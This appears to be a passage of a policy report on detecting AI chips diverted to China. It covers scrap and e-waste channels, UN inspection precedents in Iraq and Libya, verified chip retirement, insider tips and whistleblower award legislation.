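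The bigger gap is that a used server may not count as waste. Each country decides whether equipment sent abroad for repair or refurbishment is waste, and some treat it as ordinary goods. Someone moving diverted accelerators could avoid the consent procedure by describing them as used equipment for repair, which might be true if the chips still work.

The United States never joined the convention. Members may not trade this waste with non-members unless they have a separate agreement, so the Recycled Materials Association's *Basel Convention E-Amendments Set to Enter into Force on January 1, 2025* warned American recyclers that they would lose many of their export markets.

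Tracking studies have shown that paperwork is a poor guide to where discarded electronics go. The Basel Action Network, an American campaign group, worked with MIT researchers to hide trackers in 205 old printers and monitors, which it gave to charities and recyclers across the United States. It reported in 2016 that about a third had left the country, mostly for Asia. In a European study published in 2019, the group put trackers in 314 discarded computers, monitors and printers in ten countries. Nineteen left the country where they were dropped off, and the group judged that 11 of those had probably been exported illegally outside the European Union.

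Both studies predate the 2025 rules and followed household and office equipment, so their rates don't apply to data centers. They show, however, that equipment handed to a recycler may not be recycled. An owner who reports 500 accelerators as scrapped could have sold them to a dealer with a route to China, or the recycling contractor could have sold them without the owner's knowledge. A tracker in a retired server could reveal such a sale if an investigator installed it before the server left the data center and the metal case did not block the signal.

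Waste rules probably offer investigators very little help with chips already inside China. Chinese recyclers don't need to send circuit boards abroad, because China has its own smelters and a large market for used parts. China has banned solid waste imports since 2021, but the ban doesn't help investigators, who need the scrap to leave the country. Exporting it would require permission from the authorities and give foreign officials a chance to inspect it. Most of the scrap will therefore stay in China, where only Chinese officials or someone working for the recycler can examine it.

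Scrap in Southeast Asia is a better prospect, and it may include replica servers as well as real accelerators. Whoever holds the replicas allegedly used in the Supermicro case will eventually have to get rid of any that the authorities did not seize. A recycler who opened one would find no working accelerators, but the number on its convincing label might lead to a genuine server in China.

### Missile engines in Rotterdam and Jordan

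UN inspectors have already traced diverted equipment through scrap. In 2004 they found engines from monitored Iraqi missiles in scrapyards in the Netherlands and Jordan, more than a year after losing access to Iraq.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. A United Nations document (1994) describes the plan to list every item in Iraq that had both permitted and forbidden uses, and then follow what became of each one. Inspectors tracked items with tags and seals. A United Nations photograph from 1995 shows an inspector checking the tag on a Silkworm missile for signs that somebody had removed parts or copied the design.

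UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), resumed inspections in November 2002 and focused partly on the Al Samoud 2, a missile it ruled illegal in February 2003. Iraq built the missile with engines from the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. According to UN News' *UN monitors continue inspections at Al Samoud 2 missile sites in Iraq*, teams tagged finished missiles, warheads and important factory equipment.

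The inspectors also worked out how many engines there should be. Iraq had declared importing 131, but they found another 231 and put the total at 380, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. When the inspectors left in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion, 326 engines still had to be destroyed. The published figures don't fully explain the difference.

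Looters then stripped many of the sites, and traders exported Iraqi scrap from mid-2003 onward. The Arms Control Association's *More U.S. Claims on Iraq WMD Rebutted* cites UNMOVIC's figure of 130,000 tons through Jordan alone in a year. Border officials weighed the loads and checked them for explosives and radioactive material, but nobody compared the loads with the inspectors' lists.

A radiation reading led to the first discovery. In January 2004, IAEA staff visited a Rotterdam scrapyard where a small amount of lightly refined uranium ore had turned up in a shipment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraqi Weapons Sites Looted*. Their photographs showed what looked like SA-2 missile engines, and UNMOVIC sent its own experts in April.

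The team examined one engine that the company had pulled out of the scrap. According to UNMOVIC's *Seventeenth quarterly report* (2004), they compared its factory serial number with their database and found that it came from an SA-2 missile that UN inspectors had tagged and that Iraq had not declared as fired. If Iraq had declared the missile fired, the engine could have been ordinary scrap. Chip investigators would likewise need a record of lawful disposals, as well as sales, to know whether a discarded H100 is suspicious.

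Company staff remembered seeing five to 12 similar engines that January and February, and more could have passed unnoticed. They had also seen metal items marked "Iraq" or "Baghdad" in shipments from the Middle East since November 2003. The inspectors tested some of the metal with portable analyzers and found titanium and Inconel, a heat-resistant nickel alloy. They had monitored both materials in Iraq.

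In June the inspectors went to Jordan, whose government cooperated fully, and found another 20 engines. The yards also held chemical reactors, heat exchangers and a bowl for mixing missile fuel, some of which still had UN tags. Gulf News' *Missile engines found in scrapyard* quotes from a briefing by Demetrius Perricos, UNMOVIC's acting head, to the Security Council. Perricos called the visits "just a snapshot" because scrap soon moves on to other countries.

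By the end of November 2004, Jordan had destroyed 23 engines and the Netherlands 22, with an UNMOVIC inspector present each time, according to UNMOVIC's *Nineteenth quarterly report* (2004). The 45 engines equal about 14 percent of the 326 that had been awaiting destruction, though the engine from the tagged SA-2 suggests that not all 45 came from that group.

The same report shows how much the inspectors depended on their earlier lists. At Al Qaa Qaa, a weapons complex, satellite images showed that more than a third of the 1,100 structures had been destroyed. Because the inspectors had recorded what was there, they could say that about 800 pieces of chemical equipment were unaccounted for, including some 100 heat exchangers. At the Muthanna chemical weapons site, a bunker full of damaged rockets had been too dangerous to inventory in the 1990s, so Iraq sealed it under inspectors' supervision.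 When an American-led team reported that looters had broken in, UNMOVIC could no longer be sure everything was still inside, and it had no list to check the contents against.

In October 2004 the IAEA (2004) reported that entire buildings had disappeared from Iraqi nuclear sites, along with precision machines that carried IAEA seals. According to RFE/RL, none of the equipment the agency considered useful for nuclear weapons had turned up in scrapyards, possibly because a good machine tool is worth far more whole than as metal. The same is true of a working AI accelerator, so its owner will keep running it or sell it until it is worth no more than its parts.

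The chip makers' existing sales records could serve the same purpose as UNMOVIC's database. But investigators lack a reason to visit a particular scrapyard, because an H100 doesn't set off radiation alarms. They could concentrate on the companies that process high-value circuit boards. The Rotterdam company, similarly, specialized in high-grade stainless steel, and one would expect missile engines to end up at such a company. If the circuit board processors agreed to photograph accelerator boards before shredding them, investigators could search the photographs without having to be there on the right day.

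### Verified retirement

The inspectors who watched the engines being cut up could remove them from their list for good. A chip register could work the same way. Under verified retirement, an owner would have to show each chip to an independent witness before destroying it. The witness would read the chip's identity, watch it being shredded and close its entry in the register. The register would then list every chip sold as in use, in storage, transferred to a registered new owner, destroyed or missing.

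The main benefit is that owners could no longer explain missing chips by claiming to have scrapped them. A company that bought 1,000 accelerators and secretly sold 500 could not account for those 500 with a recycler's invoice alone.

The witness has to switch the chips on. Otherwise, a replica with a copied label would close the entry for a real chip still running somewhere else. Broken chips are harder to verify because they can't answer an electronic challenge. The witness would have to check the marks on the board and processor, and keep some of the chips for the maker to examine. A smuggler might buy dead accelerators from a repair workshop, forge their marks and present them in place of working ones. This would be hard to do in bulk without attracting attention, because an owner who reported that half its chips had died in a year would be claiming ten times the failure rate that CNAS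 assumed.

The cost looks modest. If owners retired a million chips a year, in 125,000 servers, the readings would take about 47,000 hours at the pace assumed earlier for data center inspections, or some 30 full-time witnesses. At $150 an hour, that is $7 million, or $7 a chip. If one chip in ten were dead and needed an hour of individual attention, the total would rise to about $22 million, or $22 a chip, for hardware that cost around $30,000 new. Travel would add to this, although witnesses could be based at the largest recyclers. Unlike an inspection of a working data center, the procedure would not interrupt operations, because the owner has already stopped using the machines.

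Where even this is too much, a witness could test a random sample from each batch. If the sample included a fake, whoever keeps the register would have to mark the whole batch as suspect until someone had tested the rest.

The time it takes to detect a missing chip is a more serious weakness than money. A chip that its owner never brings in for retirement looks the same as one still in use, so the register would need a deadline for owners to retire each chip or show that they still have it. With an eight-year limit, a chip diverted in 2024 would show up as missing in 2032, when its buyer might no longer exist. Yearly declarations would bring the deadline forward, but checking them would mean inspecting buildings again. A refundable deposit on each chip would give honest owners a reason to finish the paperwork, but a smuggler would probably treat it as another expense.

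Verified retirement also binds only owners who have registered their chips. A Chinese company running smuggled B200s has not registered them and can shred them without a witness. The register would show that those chips were missing and who first bought them, but it could not make the company present them for inspection. It would be most useful for preventing new diversion from lawful data centers, particularly as their older chips become cheap enough that a careless owner might part with them without asking questions.

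### Disposal without a record

Many chips bought by Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may soon pass through ordinary disposal channels with no such record. Since November 2023, American rules have required a license to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company will use them. Some exporters believed that this requirement had lapsed in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce a broader Biden administration rule, and the subsidiaries kept buying. Nobody has published a count, but Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* cites a source who told the South China Morning Post that the chips probably number in the hundreds of thousands. If that is right, there could be as many of them as Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China.

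The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) corrected the misunderstanding in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May. The license requirement had applied all along. But BIS added that, "until further notice", "bona fide operators of data centers" whose activities otherwise comply with the rules need not stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of the chips because of the guidance.

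The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026), calls this a "limited temporary reprieve". Hogan Lovells, in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, reads it as covering data centers that may have received chips without a valid license. Without some such assurance, an operator who learned that its chips were unlicensed would have risked enforcement whether it used them or disposed of them, because General Prohibition Ten forbids both for illegally exported items. The assurance would not protect a front company that knowingly took part in smuggling, though the guidance does not define a bona fide operator.

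BIS sensibly let these operators carry on, since ordering them to switch off hundreds of thousands of chips would have hurt companies that had acted in good faith. But it asked for nothing in return, so an operator can shred the chips without telling anyone their serial numbers, destroying evidence of who bought what during the year of confusion. Most of these machines are presumably in commercial data centers outside China, run by companies that want to stay on good terms with Nvidia and the American government, so they are among the easiest chips to register. BIS could make the permission conditional on operators filing a list of their chips now and adding a test-bench reading when each one leaves.

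## Insiders who disclose where chips are

An officer with the right to enter a warehouse or scrapyard still has to know which one to search. The people who work with the chips are the most likely to know. A technician in an unlisted data center, a clerk who books the trucks and an accountant who pays the electricity bill may each know where hundreds of diverted accelerators are. Few of them could let an inspector into the building, but they can usually give the location to someone with the legal power to enter it or to stop a shipment.

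### What an insider can supply

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A location | Which building or shipment to examine | The chips may have moved |
| Documents and serial lists | Which units someone ordered or shipped, and who paid | A packing list doesn't show where the units are now |
| Photographs and video | What equipment was in a room | The picture may be old, staged or synthetic |
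| Machine records | The identities of the chips in a server, and their faults | Anyone can edit a text file |
| A chip | Its identity, with full custody | Only the insider can say where it came from |

An address is the easiest detail for an insider to pass on, but it goes out of date the fastest. Serial numbers stay useful for longer because inspectors can still use them to trace the first buyer after the machines have moved.

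Machine records come closest to a powered check. Standard management software can list the model and serial number of every accelerator in a server within seconds, but the output is only text and could be forged. If the chip has a built-in secret key, the investigator can send the insider a random number for the chip to sign, as in a treaty inspection. A valid signature shows that the insider has access to a genuine chip with that identity, but not where the chip is. Running these commands may leave entries in the server's logs that the owner could use to identify the insider.

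Insiders will rarely hand over a chip. Taking a $30,000 accelerator from an employer is normally theft, and monitoring software will show if a working one disappears. A technician who replaces failed chips has a better chance of keeping one unnoticed. But knowingly carrying a smuggled chip may violate General Prohibition Ten, so the insider should speak to a lawyer or BIS before touching it.

### From a tip to a search

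The investigator first has to establish how the insider knows where the chips are. Someone who saw the servers last week is a better source than someone who heard about them from a driver. The investigator then looks for independent evidence, such as customs entries, an electricity contract or the maker's sales records. If this evidence fits the tip, the investigator takes it to an authority that can seek access to the site. Customs can open a container, and police can ask a court for a warrant to search a warehouse. BIS can request an end-use check, and under a future agreement a government could request a challenge inspection. The officers who gain access need the same seals, photographs and electronic readings as in any other seizure or visit.

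A tip can lead to arrests without giving inspectors access to the chips. In early 2025 Singapore arrested and charged three people over $390 million of AI servers after an anonymous tip, according to IAPS's *Issue Brief* on a proposed American whistleblower law. The tip came too late for investigators to examine the servers, which had already gone on to Malaysia. Singapore's law minister said that March that investigators did not know whether the servers had stayed there.

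A tip about a data center in China is even harder to act on, because inspectors cannot enter to examine the chips. It mainly helps investigators identify the first buyer, whose next order may still be in a country that will help them. Investigators therefore gain most from insiders who work early in the supply chain, at a server factory, reseller or freight company, and know about a shipment before it arrives.

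### The centrifuge parts on the *BBC China*

Intelligence agencies used an early tip of this kind against the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment program. The network sold gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, to Iran, North Korea and Libya. According to the IAEA's 2004 reports to its board, Libya received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for another 200 in 1997, and later ordered 10,000 of a more advanced model.

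American and British agencies had sources inside the network. One was Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who worked at Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian factory that made parts for the Libyan order. Tinner told Swiss television in 2009 that he had tipped off the CIA about the shipment. A Malaysian police report from February 2004 describes four consignments that the factory sent to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. The company said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

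Traders in Dubai put the parts on the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. The German government asked the owner to divert it, and the ship went to Taranto in southern Italy, where officials removed the containers in early October 2003. According to the Malaysian police, the wooden boxes inside carried the factory's logo, so investigators knew immediately to ask at the factory next.

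Libya had been negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States since March. It let their experts visit its weapons sites within weeks of the seizure and publicly gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs on 19 December. Because the talks were already under way, former officials disagree about how much the seizure mattered, but it made the centrifuge program very hard to deny.

IAEA inspectors then went to Libya, where they listed the equipment, took samples from it and questioned the people who had bought it. They found traces of enriched uranium on centrifuge parts, which Libya said had arrived with the imported equipment. They compared the program with Iran's and concluded that both countries had obtained much of the same technology from the same foreign sources. In January 2004 the United States flew the most sensitive equipment to Tennessee. Tips from inside the network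 had led to one ship, which helped lead to Libya's whole stock of equipment, and from that stock inspectors learned who else the network had supplied.

However, the search in Taranto missed another container of centrifuge parts on the same ship. The container reached Libya in March 2004, when Libyan officials reported it. Officers who act on a tip about 50 servers should check the rest of the cargo.

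Governments also delayed shutting the network down so that they could learn its full extent, according to Britain's official *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler Review. Parts kept reaching Libya in the meantime. Chip investigators face the same choice, because seizing the first shipment may expose the source and end the information about later ones. Waiting is harder to justify for chips that start training models as soon as they arrive than it was for centrifuge parts that Libya had not yet assembled.

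Tinner spent about four years in custody despite his help. German police arrested him in October 2004, and he was held mostly in Switzerland until his release in December 2008. A Swiss court convicted him in 2012 but did not send him back to prison.

### Testing a photograph or a serial list

American intelligence was badly wrong about Iraq in the same period, partly because it trusted an insider. An Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, described trucks fitted out as biological weapons laboratories. A presidential commission found in 2005 that American analysts had relied on his account without being able to question him directly. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trucks used at one site, but analysts dismissed it as Iraqi deception. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had lied.

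A reseller may send a false tip about chips to get BIS to investigate a competitor, and a dismissed employee may send one for revenge. A smuggler could report an empty warehouse to draw attention away from a full one. Some self-serving tips are true, such as a broker's accurate report on a rival, so an investigator can use the motive to decide how carefully to check a tip, but not to decide whether it is right.

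If an insider sends a photograph, the investigator should ask for the original file, which may record when and on what device it was taken, and search online for earlier copies. The investigator should also check that the cable trays, power sockets and safety signs fit the country and the building. Image generators can now produce a convincing server room, so a picture with nothing to check it against is weak evidence. A new picture that includes a code word is better, but the insider has to risk taking a camera back into the room to get it.

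A photograph of a genuine serial label can mislead if the label has been moved to another machine. According to the Supermicro indictment, as described in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), a recording from 18 December 2025 shows Sun, the broker, and other people using a hair dryer to swap the machines' serial labels the day before Commerce officers came to inspect them. A photograph of the replicas the next morning would have shown the real machines' serial numbers. The recording was far better evidence than the labels, and an employee with access to a building's cameras could supply something similar.

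The maker can check whether the serial numbers on an insider's list belong to real units, whether the models match and whether the units went to one customer. These checks would catch most invented numbers but not numbers copied from a packing list, so the investigator also needs details that the packing list lacks. Server makers may record which eight accelerators they installed in each machine, and serial numbers read from the machines should fall into the same groups, except where technicians have replaced chips. If the list includes a replacement that the maker supplied under warranty, the insider has probably seen the machine or its records since delivery.

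Passing two tests is much stronger evidence than passing one, if the tests are independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one tip in five is true. If 90 percent of true tips and 30 percent of false ones pass the photograph test, a pass raises the probability that the tip is true from 20 to 43 percent. If 80 percent of true tips and 5 percent of false ones then pass the serial test, a second pass raises it to 92 percent. But a former employee with old photographs and an old inventory would pass both tests even after the owner had moved the chips, so the investigator also needs recent evidence.

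The tests can also expose the insider. An owner who suspects a leak can give each employee a slightly different inventory and see which version investigators act on. An investigator who asks the chip's maker about one unusual serial number, or sends police to one rack, may reveal the source to the owner. Investigators can reduce this risk by hiding the lookup among many others and having officers check the whole room.

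### What a whistleblower could earn

The United States has no dedicated reward for reporting smuggled chips. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create one at BIS, modeled on a program at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The SEC program has helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade and has received reports from over 130 countries, according to IAPS, which supports the bill.

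The text that the Senate adopted, reproduced by congress.wiki (2026), would let Commerce pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines it collects because of their information. People who reported together would split the award equally. Foreigners would qualify unless they were personally on one of three American sanctions or export blacklists, so working for a blacklisted company would not by itself disqualify a Chinese technician. Reports could be anonymous, but Commerce could require a name before paying. Whistleblowers would have to submit their information under penalty of perjury to earn an award, and Commerce could ban people who repeatedly sent reports it found not credible.

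Awards could be very large or very small, depending on how much BIS can collect. BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction. If a reseller diverted ten servers worth $400,000 each, the fine could reach $8 million and the award $2.4 million. But if the reseller were a shell company with $50,000 in the bank, the award could not exceed $15,000. IAPS acknowledges that small foreign resellers are hard to fine and may be unable to pay, but argues that many server makers and distributors do enough business in the United States for BIS to collect. The incentive to report would therefore be weakest for insiders at front companies, who know the most about where the chips went.

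Insiders may also earn nothing for helping investigators find chips. The Senate text lists property forfeiture among the results the program should reward, but it calculates awards only from fines. A tip that led Malaysian customs to 30 servers would apparently earn nothing if it led to no American fine. A fixed payment for each diverted chip that officers recover would solve this problem.

The bill also limits awards for some of the people best placed to notice a deception, such as employees of firms that do compliance work or internal audits for the violator. They would qualify if they had reported the problem internally and waited 120 days, which is enough time to move the chips out of a warehouse. They could go to Commerce at once if they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation. An auditor who was shown replicas instead of the real hardware might have reason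 to believe this.

A House committee approved its own version of the bill by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. It was still pending in the House in June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). In July, senators planned to add three other chip bills to the annual defense bill, but the report reproduced in *Tech* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, does not list this one. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

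In the meantime, an insider can try reporting to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which rewards tips about money laundering and sanctions violations. In March 2026 FinCEN proposed detailed rules for its reward program. The table compares these rules with the Senate bill.

| | Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | FinCEN program |
|---|---|---|
| Violations covered | Export controls | Money laundering and sanctions |
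| Award | 10 to 30 percent of fines collected | 10 to 30 percent of penalties collected |
| Minimum penalty | None | More than $1 million |
| Compliance staff | Some excluded, with exceptions | Eligible |
| People outside the United States | Eligible | Eligible |
| Awards so far | None, because it is not yet law | Apparently none by April 2026 |

Subject to Inquiry's *300 Million Reasons to Talk* (2026) explains that FinCEN would pay whistleblowers from a $300 million fund and would exclude people convicted of crimes related to the case. The Senate's chip bill has no such exclusion, so a smuggler who reported the other members of a scheme might still collect. FinCEN would normally award the full 30 percent when the government collects $15 million or less, according to FindKnowDo's *FinCEN Proposes Whistleblower Program for AML and Sanctions Violations* (2026). An insider could therefore expect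 at most $4.5 million from a $15 million case.

FinCEN has taken tips since 2021, but the title of a law firm's article, Constantine Cannon's *FinCEN Moves Another Step Closer to Issuing Its First Award* (2026), implies that it had not yet paid anyone. The program also fits chip smuggling poorly, because an insider can earn an award only if the Treasury or the Justice Department acts, and a BIS fine alone doesn't count. But according to FinCEN's *Whistleblower Program* page, the agency shares tips with the Justice Department's export control section, so a tip can still reach prosecutors who handle chip cases.

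BIS offers companies a different incentive. It has said it will treat a company more leniently in a future case if the company's tip about someone else's serious violation leads to enforcement, according to LexBlog. This gives a distributor a reason to report a strange order from a competitor's customer, but it doesn't reward the distributor's employee.

### What an employee risks

Insiders face the greatest risks in China, where buying the chips is legal but reporting them may be a crime. Giving state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organization carries five to ten years in prison under Chinese law, and up to life in especially serious cases. In 2023 China extended its counter-espionage law to other documents and data that concern national security. Its Data Security Law also forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign law enforcement agency without official approval,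 and a list of serial numbers copied from a server could well count as such data. An American award cannot protect insiders from these laws while they or their families remain in China.

Employees in Southeast Asia face less danger from the state but have little protection against their employers. Malaysia's whistleblower law protects people who report to a Malaysian enforcement agency, so it would not cover a technician who wrote only to BIS. Singapore has no general whistleblower law. Employers there can also dismiss or sue someone who takes confidential records.

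The Senate bill would let a whistleblower who suffered retaliation sue in an American court for reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs. It does not explicitly extend this right to jobs abroad. In 2014 an American appeals court rejected a claim by a Taiwanese compliance officer whom Siemens had dismissed in China, because the comparable protection in American securities law did not apply there. Without clearer wording, a court could reject a Malaysian data center technician's claim for the same reason.

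Commerce would have to keep the whistleblower's identity confidential, with exceptions. Under the text on congress.wiki, it could share the information with a foreign law enforcement agency under whatever assurances it thought appropriate, and it might have to disclose the information to a defendant in a public case. Commerce would have most reason to share the tips most likely to lead to chips, because a search abroad usually needs local police. An insider can limit the danger by reporting through a lawyer and leaving the job before anyone acts on the tip.

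An AI agreement could reduce the risk by making conversations with staff routine. Scher and Thiergart judge that whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective, have strong precedent and could verify many kinds of claims, including those about chip production. Iraq is a less encouraging precedent for interviews. In November 2002 the Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private and to take them and their families abroad. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Council that his inspectors had asked 11 people for private interviews in Baghdad by late January 2003 and that none had agreed. A few agreed the next month.

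People who volunteer for a private interview or are picked out by inspectors draw attention. If a data center has forty technicians, inspectors could interview each one privately, for the same length of time and with the same questions. Management would then learn little from who was interviewed, although it could still coach the staff beforehand.

### What happened to cases inside Commerce

An insider who accepts these risks expects someone to act. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reports that dozens of Commerce Department investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025. The report of 3 December, as quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), attributes this to interference from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and others. It describes investigators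 so frustrated that they began passing cases to the FBI. One former official told CBS News that "cases died inside Commerce."

In November, YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) gave more detail about one case, the investigation of Megaspeed. Drawing on other outlets' reporting, it says investigators were told to clear all contact with Nvidia through Jeffrey Kessler, the political appointee who runs BIS. Nvidia's general counsel had called Kessler some weeks earlier. Investigators were also ordered not to name Megaspeed in communications outside the department, which would have made it harder to ask a foreign government or a supplier about the company's chips.

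A BIS spokesman replied that the bureau "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book" and that enforcement was at an all-time high. A Commerce official said Kessler had told the agents to follow normal procedure and had not directed them to share information with Nvidia. Nvidia said its lawyer had called to provide information and help stop illegal shipments. These replies concern the Megaspeed case and came three weeks before the wider CBS report, so they don't address the claim about dozens of investigations. YAC News cautions that the order of events does not prove that the call caused the instruction or that the instruction changed the case.

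Former employees may have their own grievances, and officials sometimes have good reasons to stop a weak investigation. But in all the accounts, senior officials controlled what investigators could do. The department could rebut the broader claim by publishing how many cases it opened, closed and referred in 2025.

When a case moves to the FBI, agents can ask a court for a search warrant inside the United States, but abroad they depend on local police. BIS officers, not FBI agents, carry out end-use checks. The FBI also has to build a criminal case, and according to Lawfare, exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations. An insider's messages may therefore be more useful to the FBI than a list of serial numbers, because they can show what the seller knew.

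The allegations also expose a weakness in the whistleblower bill. The commerce secretary would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and would also decide on awards, and the bill provides no appeal. An insider who distrusted the department and went only to the FBI would get no award, because the bill rewards only information given to Commerce. Congress could fix this by letting reports to the Justice Department qualify and having an inspector general review those that Commerce rejects.

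Prosecutors can also get information from people who have already been caught. Sun's plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes, which dates the agreement to 12 November 2026, about five weeks after his reported plea. His sentencing is set for September 2027, and a judge may give him a shorter sentence if he helps. That gives him a reason to cooperate, but also a reason to exaggerate what others did, so prosecutors need to check his account against shipping records and messages.

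If the indictment is right, Sun may know which warehouses held the real servers, who collected them and which Chinese companies paid. But the charges became public in March 2026, so his knowledge of locations was probably about eight months old, or older, by the time of the agreement. American agents also cannot get to the servers that reached China. He is more likely to lead them to a storage unit full of replicas, or to a broker who is still buying.
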